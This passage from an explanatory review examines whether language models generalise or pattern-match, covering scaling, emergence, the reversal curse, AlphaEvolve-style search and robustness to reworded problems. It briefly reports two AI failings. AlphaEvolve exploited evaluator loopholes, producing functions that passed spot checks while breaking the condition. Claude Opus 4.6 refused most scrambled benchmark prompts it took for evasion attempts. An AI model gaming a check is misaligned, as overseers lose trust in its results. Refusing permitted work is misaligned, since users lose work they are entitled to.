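The theory would explain why GPT-4 could decode a shift of 13 but not a shift of 2, which people seldom use online. But Michaud and colleagues count both a stored fact and a general algorithm as a skill. The power law is the same whether GPT-4 had a separate skill for each shift, which would fit the pattern-matching view, or a partly formed skill for shifting letters by any amount, which would fit the gradual view.

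It also matters whether "more data" means new text or the same text repeated. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to models that train on the same text several times, and assumes that repetition does not create new rare skills. On that assumption, a larger model trained on the same text soon runs out of things to learn.

### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

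In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. This seems to be a problem for the view that understanding grows gradually.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a score that counts only exactly right answers can jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability *q*. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *q*¹⁰.

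| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 50 to 70 per cent would hardly change its score on a test of 100 questions, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent would look like a breakthrough. Dziri and colleagues used the same formula to argue that models must fail on long problems, but it also implies that slow progress on single steps can suddenly make long problems solvable.

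Some researchers dispute that changing the metric removes the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues object that some smooth metrics can improve when a model has not got better at the task. One example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100 per cent on the first option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though both models ignore the question. Du and colleagues also found that some abilities appeared only once a model's pretraining error had fallen below a certain level, even on continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some tasks, such as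 modular arithmetic, still show jumps after a change of metric.

The gradual view doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. In Nanda and colleagues' network, accuracy on new sums really did jump, even though the mechanism behind it had been forming for thousands of passes. But the dispute does show that we can't infer how much a model understands directly from a benchmark curve, whatever its shape.

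### Learning a fact in more than one wording

If models learn general rules from varied text, the variety should affect how well they learn them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, then trained them further to answer questions about half of the people. They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half.

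When each person had only one biography, the model could recite it almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Larger models and more than 1,000 repetitions of the same text did not solve the problem. But when each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in different orders, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. It was only 41 per cent when the wording varied but the order was fixed, and 70 per cent when the same six sentences appeared in five different orders.

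Allen-Zhu and Li then trained simple classifiers to read the facts off the model's internal state as it read a biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers could barely predict the employer until just before the text named it. The model had tied the employer to everything that came earlier, as if it had learned "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta", so a question that gave only the name left out most of the cue. With five shuffled biographies per person, the model had attached the facts to the person, and the classifiers could read off all six almost perfectly before the text had given any of them.

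A model can therefore have a fact in its weights but fail to produce it because a question is worded differently, and this failure comes partly from the training text. When that text included many biographies of some people, the model also answered more questions about others who had only one. It seems to have learned a general way of storing facts about people, not just more sentences.

Defenders of the pattern-matching view can answer that a system which understood the sentence "She worked at Meta" would not need to see it in several forms. And if developers rewrite their training data, as Allen-Zhu and Li recommend, a good score on reworded questions may show only that the rewritten data already covered those wordings. The study also concerns facts, while solving a reworded problem requires a method as well.

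### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversal curse is the hardest case for the compression argument. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave the models the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). A person would see the two directions as the same fact, and a model that had learned the reality behind the sentence ought to give the name.

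Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely, so many never appear in both orders. Training the model on reversed text as well, with names kept intact, mostly helped. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama, which predicts each next word from the words before it, scored 0 per cent on one reversal test, while GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80 per cent.

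The reversal curse does not strictly contradict the link between prediction and compression. To predict the end of "Daphne Barrington is the director of", a model needs only to get from the name to the film. Storing the link from the film to the name doesn't improve its predictions if the reverse sentence never appears in training. But this weakens Sutskever's inference from good prediction to an understanding of what lies behind the text, because the model acquires only the part of that understanding that helps with the predictions it makes in training.

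### Where the methods come from

Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which documents in a sample of the pretraining data had most influenced particular outputs of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Different factual questions drew mostly on different documents, as one would expect if the model looks up stored facts. For three kinds of simple mathematical problem, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence others of the same kind. Many of these documents showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code.

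In Nadia's case, the model would be drawing on explanations of how to multiply and subtract, not on a stored problem about 48 rolls. That fits the gradual view better than it fits a simple picture of retrieval. However, the documents still showed the method, so the study gives no evidence that models find methods nobody has written down. Its tasks were also simple and of only three kinds.

Later researchers have tried to teach procedures directly. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before they saw any ordinary text. This improved their later learning of language, code and mathematics. But *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of procedural data strengthened different skills. This training seems to give models a collection of procedures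 more than a single general ability to reason.

Sutskever now puts more weight on the limits. In a second interview with Patel in 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said he would expect a better career from a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He also doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. His view is close to Chollet's complaint about inefficient learning, although Sutskever thinks a better way of training exists.

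### What to expect if understanding is gradual

If models come to understand gradually, rewording problems or changing the names in them should reduce newer models' accuracy less than older models', and the drop should persist longest on rare kinds of problem. That result alone would be weak evidence, because people who think models match patterns also expect improvement wherever developers have trained on altered problems. A better test uses a kind of alteration that nobody has trained on. Newer models should lose less accuracy there too if rules have been replacing memorised answers, but about as much as before if only the stock of patterns has grown.

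Another test is to change a problem so that it needs a different method. If Nadia's rolls are sold in bags of 5, a model with a general method should change its calculation, while one with a larger stock of templates may go on subtracting. Training on several wordings of some problems should also improve a model's answers to problems that appeared in only one wording, as it did with the biographies. And researchers who look inside models should find the beginnings of a rule before test scores improve.

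The gradual view implies that models' first discoveries will stay close to known methods and later ones will move further away. The geometry result of May 2026, which used known tools in an unexpected way, is the sort of analogy Hinton had in mind. Discoveries could still arrive suddenly, because a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete a long proof.

More robust models should also discover more than fragile ones when both have the same number of attempts and the same checker. If a fragile model with many attempts discovers just as much, models may still come to understand gradually, but that would explain little about discovery.

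Hinton doubts that imitation alone will take models far beyond people. In the interview in The Singju Post, he compared models that learn from human text to early Go programs that copied experts' moves, which could never become much better than the experts. AlphaGo surpassed the experts after playing against itself. Hinton suggests that a language model could do something similar by reasoning from its own beliefs, finding contradictions and correcting them, which would give it training data that no person had written.

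## The view that discovery comes from trying and checking

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks all discovery works like AlphaGo's games against itself, by trying many things and keeping what succeeds. In his view, a source of ideas can be unreliable as long as it produces enough different ideas and something picks out the good ones. If so, a model that gets a problem wrong when a name in it is changed may still make discoveries.

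### Sutton's argument

Sutton's talk *AI Creativity and Discovery* (2026) starts with an old joke about a reviewer who says a paper is novel and good, but that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton applies it to systems that learn from examples, including language models. When such a system follows its training examples, its output is good because the examples were good. When it departs from them, it does so because it picks each next word partly at random, and nothing makes the result good. In answers to factual questions, people call these departures hallucinations.

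Sutton describes discovery as "trying many things and seeing which work" and then keeping the best. It has three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. In natural selection, for example, mutation produces variants, the environment tests them, and the survivors pass on their genes. A model that has learned only from examples varies its answers from one run to the next but can't evaluate them, so it can't selectively keep the good ones. When someone asks a model for ten pictures and picks the best, that person does the evaluation and retention, and Sutton counts the whole process as a discovery. He adds that the variation should be partly informed, since good scientists don't choose theories at random.

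*Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021) traces the idea to a 1960 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell, which philosophers and psychologists argued about for the next half century. Sutton extends the idea to how neural networks learn. He says that in standard training, the variation comes from the random starting weights, and the algorithm that then adjusts them adds no randomness.

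The claim that output is never both novel and good is false if taken strictly. Nanda and colleagues' network correctly answered sums it had never seen, and it did so by using a rule it had learned, not by chance. But the view is still right that answers need checking, because a network that applies a rule correctly to one problem and wrongly to the next may give both answers with equal confidence.

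Sutton accepts that some AI systems make discoveries. He lists AlphaGo; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaProof, which looks for proofs that a computer can check; and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Claude Code is the most telling example because it relies on a language model but can also run a program, see whether the tests pass and try again. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, the talk criticizes only models that don't evaluate their output as they run, and it is an open question how far checking can extend beyond games, programming and other testable tasks.

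The contrast with language models is less sharp than the talk suggests, because most leading models in 2026 have learned not only from examples but also through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which supplies variation, evaluation and retention. Sutton concedes in the talk that some language models go beyond imitation. Yet he said again in Shanghai in July 2026 that language models lack goals and rewards, according to a Chinese news report, *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"; Jin, 2026). That describes pretraining well, but not the reinforcement learning that now usually follows it.

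### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, builds Sutton's three steps around a language model. One of its first successes was on cap sets, which are easiest to picture with the card game SET. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three varieties. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such trio. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, which make far too many collections to try them all. But a computer can quickly check any one collection by looking at all its trios.

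The search then goes as follows.

1. A person writes a simple program that builds a collection, and an evaluator, a second program that scores the result. For cap sets, the score could be the number of cards, with a failing mark if any trio forms a set.
2. The system puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, and a language model writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores what it builds.
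4. The system keeps the programs with the highest scores and returns to step 2.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that FunSearch built cap sets that beat the best known bounds and found better rules for packing items into bins. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, improved methods for multiplying matrices of complex numbers and a lower bound on how many equal spheres can touch a central one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison that lists several differences between the two systems.

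| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Detailed context and feedback |

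FunSearch is the best evidence for Sutton's view. It used small models from the period when GPT-4 could not reliably add in base 9, and larger models did no better. A model could write any number of useless programs without affecting the result, because the evaluator discarded them.

Both systems search among programs that build objects, rather than among the objects themselves. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate why with the problem of drawing as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. Each of the 1,225 pairs of points can be joined or not, which gives more than 10³⁶⁸ possible drawings. The best one, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular, so a short program can describe it. Most irregular drawings have no short description, so a search among short programs mostly avoids them.

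But a request to a language model takes much more time and computation than checking one drawing. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that do the searching. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one request to the model can lead to millions of trials. Programs that search broadly tend to do best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do best later.

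### What AlphaEvolve found in 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. It matched the best known result on most, improved on it for several, and fell short of it on some. Preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours.

One of the improvements concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The space here is a finite grid with *p* positions along each side, where *p* is a prime number and a line that leaves one side comes back in at the other. The aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

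¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The first two terms were already known, so the advance lay in the small remainder. Another AI system, Deep Think, then proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into one that Lean could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and people checked it by hand. The set itself was close to one in a paper that the researchers had not given to AlphaEvolve.

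The prompt made a large difference. In a related problem about Nikodym sets in a plane of *q*² points, mathematicians already knew how to build a set that leaves out roughly *q*^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve's sets at first left out only on the order of *q* log *q*. For *q* = 10,201, *q*^(3/2) is about 11 times *q* log *q*. The researchers ran AlphaEvolve again and told it that *q*^(3/2) was possible, but not how to reach it. It immediately came much closer and eventually matched the known result. People who knew a subject well also got much better results from AlphaEvolve than people who didn't.

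This complicates the idea that robustness doesn't matter, since whether the system found a known construction depended on one extra sentence in the prompt. But that sentence added information, which changing a name does not. And because the evaluator measured every set, the poorer prompt produced a worse set rather than a false claim.

The choice of score mattered too. In one problem, the task was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but it doesn't distinguish two cylinders that nearly touch from two that are far apart. A score based on distances improves as the cylinders get closer to touching, and using it made the search faster and more successful. Evaluators could also have loopholes. When one tested a condition only at selected points, such as that a function is never negative, AlphaEvolve sometimes found functions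 that passed the test but broke the condition elsewhere. The method therefore depends on the quality of its evaluators, which people wrote for these problems.

The results also depended on which language model proposed the programs, though less than one might expect. On one problem about inequalities, a cheap model needed about twice as many requests as a strong one whose tokens cost 15 to 30 times as much. The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in weaker ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker models' ideas are worse on average but more varied.

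They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics" but would have taken people too long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They were writing in November 2025 about a system that improves a numerical score. A proof that is almost right has no obvious score, and the theorems of 2026 came from models that write proofs.

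### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the weights of their language models unchanged, while reinforcement learning updates them. This may teach a model something new, as self-play did for AlphaGo, or it may only make the model more likely to do what it could already do.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights was trained on 2,000 competition problems and then attempted 821 others.

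| Training steps | Accuracy with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it could no longer solve about 43 problems that the base model could. On AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, another trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that its base model solved. In part of a programming test, a trained model solved 20 problems, 19 of which its base model had also solved.

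A base model might do well over many attempts just by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. They could judge the solutions to six AIME problems that the base model rarely got right, and five of the six had at least one valid solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because an answer must pass a set of tests.

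The evidence that training added little is stronger than the evidence that it reduced coverage. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms. Three raised coverage on the 821 problems slightly above the base model's, and all six did so on an easier benchmark. The losses in coverage grew as training went on.

Their explanation is that training can reward only what the model happens to produce. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, could start from random moves because a Go board never offers more than a few hundred. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step and would almost never reach a right answer by chance. It needs pretraining to produce sensible attempts, but pretraining also limits which attempts it makes. The number of attempts per problem matters as well. Most of these experiments allow eight during training, so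 a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has only about an 8 per cent chance of solving it at least once. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites later work that traces the lost coverage partly to rare successes of this kind.

Yue and colleagues found one kind of training that clearly raised coverage. When a smaller model learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that a model can acquire new methods, but it doesn't show where those methods first came from. They could have come from DeepSeek-R1's own reinforcement learning or from its much larger base model.

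Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can go further. The best-known contrary result is ProRL, a 2025 study of much longer training. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL claims that long training lets a model solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that this happened on some hard programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, while progress levelled off on others. It adds that apparent conflicts between studies often come from differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

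*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes training that starts by finding problems at the edge of what a base model can solve. The model then receives guidance from a teacher on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what it has learned. Accuracy rose for three families of models, both with one attempt and with 256. Because the new methods came from the teacher, this doesn't show that a model can find them by trial and error alone.

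Work from the autumn of 2026 mostly sides with Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* cites a count in which only 0 to 1 per cent of problems on two benchmarks were solved by the trained model alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive": a trained model scored higher with up to 16 attempts, and its base model scored higher with 64. But the test had only 30 problems, and the trained model's lead of 4.8 percentage points is fewer than two of them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated, and its subtitle credits the training with "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

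Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that training expands a model's abilities only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. By that definition, almost no training could add an ability, because a language model usually gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, and so the base model would eventually produce any given proof. Yue and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts.

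By that practical standard, making a model more reliable can be enough for a discovery. If a base model would write a certain proof once in a billion attempts and training raises this to once in a thousand, finding the proof becomes practical, even if the base model could already produce every step. Yue and colleagues' models had at most 32 billion weights and trained mainly on problems with known answers. The companies whose models proved the theorems of 2026 have not released the base versions, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on them.

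The loss of variety may matter more for discovery than for school problems. Training that concentrates a model on solutions that usually work helps it answer routine questions correctly, but an open problem may need an approach that usually fails.

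## How much accuracy a change of wording costs

Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing and capital letters, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). According to Golsefid, these changes moved accuracy on a single task by as much as 76 percentage points. Many researchers came to see this sensitivity as a basic weakness of language models.

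If understanding grows by degrees, newer models should lose less accuracy when a problem is reworded. Recent tests mostly support this for ordinary rewording, but the size of the loss depends heavily on what the testers change, which model they test and how they mark the answers.

### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model may get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of the way someone has worded it. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta dated October 2026, separate the two causes by asking each question in many versions. They score every answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then they split the variance of the scores, which measures how much they differ, into two parts:

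Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

*Y* is the score, *D* is the question and *P* is the version of the question. The first part is the variance between questions' average scores, so it is large when a model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The second part is the average variance between versions of the same question.

Suppose a model answers question A correctly in all four wordings and question B in two of the four. Six of its eight answers are right, so its average score is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Its averages on the two questions, 1 and 0.5, are both 0.25 away from 0.75, so the variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625. The scores on A don't vary and those on B have a variance of 0.25, so the average variance between wordings of the same question is (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for two thirds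 of the total variance.

In the real tests, changes to the text accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A large share of the variance can accompany a tiny loss of accuracy. For example, if a model answers 99 questions correctly in all four wordings and one more in only two of the four, its accuracy is 99.5 per cent. Wording accounts for about half of the variance in that case because there is so little variance in total.

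The share is also an upper bound, because a model's answer can change from one run to the next even when the question stays the same. A model that gets question B right half of the time under any wording may well get it right in two wordings out of four. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not tell this luck from an effect of wording, and the second part of their formula includes both. They did reduce the randomness for Claude by using a temperature of zero; temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word. They would have had to run every version several times to separate luck from wording completely.

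### Synonyms, typing errors and stray spaces

Romanou and colleagues averaged accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences. GPT-4o reworded the questions, and simple programs made the other changes. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Change to the question | Points lost by Claude Opus 4.5 | Points lost by GPT-5 |
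|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.08 | 4.83 |
| New sentence structure | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Free rewording | −0.07 (a gain) | 4.55 |
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| Stray spaces throughout the text | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Common small words deleted | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Typing errors | 4.28 | 9.32 |

The study's headline figures are the largest drops in accuracy within each group of changes. Rewording lowered accuracy by up to 0.38 points for Claude and 5.66 for GPT-5. Among changes that damage the words themselves, the largest drops were 6.49 points for Claude, caused by stray spaces, and 9.32 for GPT-5, caused by typing errors.

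The program damaged the questions severely. When adding typing errors, it gave each word a 50 per cent chance of containing one. When adding stray spaces, it had a 10 per cent chance of inserting up to ten after each character, so a question about Nadia's rolls might end "How ma    ny rolls ar  e left?" A person can still read this, but a model receives text as tokens, and a gap inside a word replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar ones. These changes test whether a model can read a bad copy of a question more than whether it depends on a particular phrasing.

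Rewording hardly affected Claude. GPT-5 lost an average of 5.66 points, but its result is harder to interpret because it lost at least 3.5 points under every change in the study except extra characters at the start and end of the prompt. Spaces around punctuation marks lowered its score by 3.68 points, so the new words may explain only part of the 5.66. That average is also uncertain, because resampling the six benchmarks to see how much it depended on the choice of tests gave a range from 0.69 to 12.35.

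Written reasoning helped Claude only a little with garbled questions, even though it gives a model the chance to work out what they mean. Claude's average loss from typing errors, deleted words and stray spaces fell from 2.79 points to 2.38 when it reasoned step by step. Both losses are smaller than those in the table, perhaps partly because this comparison left out answers that the marking program could not read. A second model graded the reasoning and rated it lower when the questions were damaged.

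### Reworded problems that need a calculation

Claims about discovery concern reasoning, but many multiple-choice questions mainly test recall. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 436 textbook problems on the atmosphere and the environment and used language models to reword each one in five ways. The models under test had to write a program for each problem, which the researchers ran to get the answer. They tested nine models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 16 set-ups.

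GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 98.6 per cent of the original problems and 96.8 per cent of the reworded ones. This difference has a *p*-value of 0.039, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 4 per cent of the time if wording made no difference. But 16 independent comparisons have a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05 by luck. After the researchers corrected for this, no set-up showed a significant effect. The largest change was an improvement by DeepSeek-V4-pro without reasoning, which rose from 82.6 to 86.2 per cent. Ran and colleagues think the model had trouble with the original textbook prose.

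They also ran every problem three times, so they could compare rewording with rerunning, which *Brittlebench* could not do. GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 93.8 per cent of the problems in all five rewordings, 1.4 per cent in none, and the remaining 4.8 per cent in only some. When it attempted the original wording again, its results also differed on 4.8 per cent of the problems. Across all 16 set-ups, the share of problems with mixed results across rewordings was between 0.9 and 1.5 times the share whose results changed on a rerun. Rewording a problem therefore changed these models' results little more than rerunning it did. Rewording may still have a small effect, since the researchers estimate that their design would miss a shift of less than about two points.

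Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) found much the same in *TEMPER*, using 900 simpler problems from GSM8K, MultiArith (another arithmetic benchmark) and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Neutral rewording changed the accuracy of 18 models by a little over 1 point on average, in no consistent direction. GPT-5 gained 0.3 points on GSM8K and lost 0.5 on the science questions, so its larger losses in *Brittlebench* may reflect minimal reasoning or harder questions. This was a mild test, though, because the rewording mostly added bland words such as "standard" and "ordinary" and kept the information in the same order.

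Dokme and colleagues mainly studied emotional wording, which lowered models' accuracy by 2 to 10 points, and used neutral rewording only as a control. In one problem, Elvis leaves his house and drives at 18 miles per hour, west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours. The model must work out how far he is from his house. A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, correctly answered 54 miles for both the original and a neutral rewording. Given a version with a complaint about his "nauseating" trips, it answered 234, the total distance driven.

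An unusual style alone did not cause such errors in tests on two small models. Archaic and bureaucratic versions of the problems did not lower accuracy, while revolting details in an unemotional voice lowered it by about 3.5 points. Dokme and colleagues conclude that emotionally loaded content competes for the model's attention, which makes it more like an irrelevant clause than a rewording. Stronger models lost less accuracy. GPT-5.4 fell from 97.0 to 95.8 per cent on GSM8K. It still scored 95.8 after another model had removed the emotion from the problems, so something else in the rewriting may have caused the drop.

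Golsefid tested four models on 100 school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had also used, changing the problems at five levels of severity. A model's collapse point was the lowest level at which its accuracy fell below 80 per cent of its score on the original problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98 per cent on the originals, so it would collapse below 78.4 per cent. None of the four models collapsed at any level of rewording or layout change. Only phi4-mini, a small open-weight model, collapsed under typing errors and similar noise.

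However, a model can lose almost a fifth of its accuracy without reaching the collapse point. Golsefid also calculated a score that gives more weight to the most heavily altered problems:

Stability = Σ(correctness × amount of change) / Σ(amount of change)

For rewording, this score was 1.5 points below original accuracy for o4-mini and 3.8 points below for phi4-mini. The other two models were in between. All four are smaller or older than the leading models of 2026.

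On problems that need a calculation, neutral rewording seems to lower strong models' accuracy by between zero and about two points. Changes of wording alone therefore no longer provide much support for the pattern-matching view. But small drops don't prove that models have learned general rules, since developers may have trained them on many wordings.

### Text that a model has to unscramble

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) makes 13 changes to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, most of which go well beyond rewording. Three work on whole words. For example, one inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and another replaces words with their opposites and supplies a glossary. The other ten scramble the text by reversing the letters of each word, writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, or mixing it with a second problem letter by letter. Where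 the text needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule, and the model has to recover the problem before solving it.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent. The open-weight models did far worse, with average drops of up to 54 per cent, and some scored zero when the scrambling split words into single letters. All the models did fairly well on the three changes to whole words, which are closest to rewording and renaming.

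Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52 per cent because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved scrambled symbols, not because it got the mathematics wrong. Golikov and colleagues suspect that these prompts triggered its safety filters because they resembled attempts to get around its rules. A table showing only accuracy would make Claude look about as fragile as the weakest open-weight models.

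These results support the gradual view more strongly than the results on rewording do. GPT-4 failed on rare ciphers, but GPT-5.4 can recover a scrambled competition problem and solve it almost as often as the plain version. OpenAI seems unlikely to have trained it on many competition problems in this form, although the company has not published its training data. But a strong model can still depend on the direction of the text. Gemini solved 99 per cent of the 2024 problems when the lines ran alternately left to right and right to left, but only 65 per cent when the text ran down one column and up the next.

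The open-weight models' failures are harder to interpret because a model may decode the text wrongly and then reason well about the wrong problem. Golikov and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if the model reached the 32,000-token limit before finishing, which penalises models that use many tokens to decode the text.

### When the marking causes the loss

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from the way testers mark answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. Testers often mark multiple-choice answers by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without reading a full reply. In other tests, a program searches the reply for a particular form of words. With either method, a model can lose marks even though it would give the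 correct answer in another form.

On ARC-Challenge, the open-weight model Gemma-2 scored between 25 and 90 per cent under the usual marking, depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second language model compared the replies with the correct answers. Hua and colleagues found little difference between the two marking methods on MATH, a benchmark whose marking program already recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

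Better marking does not remove the sensitivity entirely. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. 73 per cent of the questions got the same verdict under every template. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the figure was 52 per cent. The average score stays steady because the answers that a new template corrects roughly offset the ones it makes wrong.

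Scores in other studies are distorted in similar ways. When Romanou and colleagues damaged the words in programming tasks, Qwen-32B's score fell from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent. The model had copied broken words such as "numbe r" into its programs, so they could not run. Ran and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, lost 10.7 points when they changed the instructions but not the problems. In one example they examined, the model's physics was still correct, but it had left default values out of its program.

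Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.75 per cent on unaltered GSM8K problems in *Brittlebench* but 96.8 per cent on a sample of 400 in *TEMPER*. Differences in prompts and marking probably explain most of this 43-point gap, which is far larger than any loss from neutral rewording in either study.

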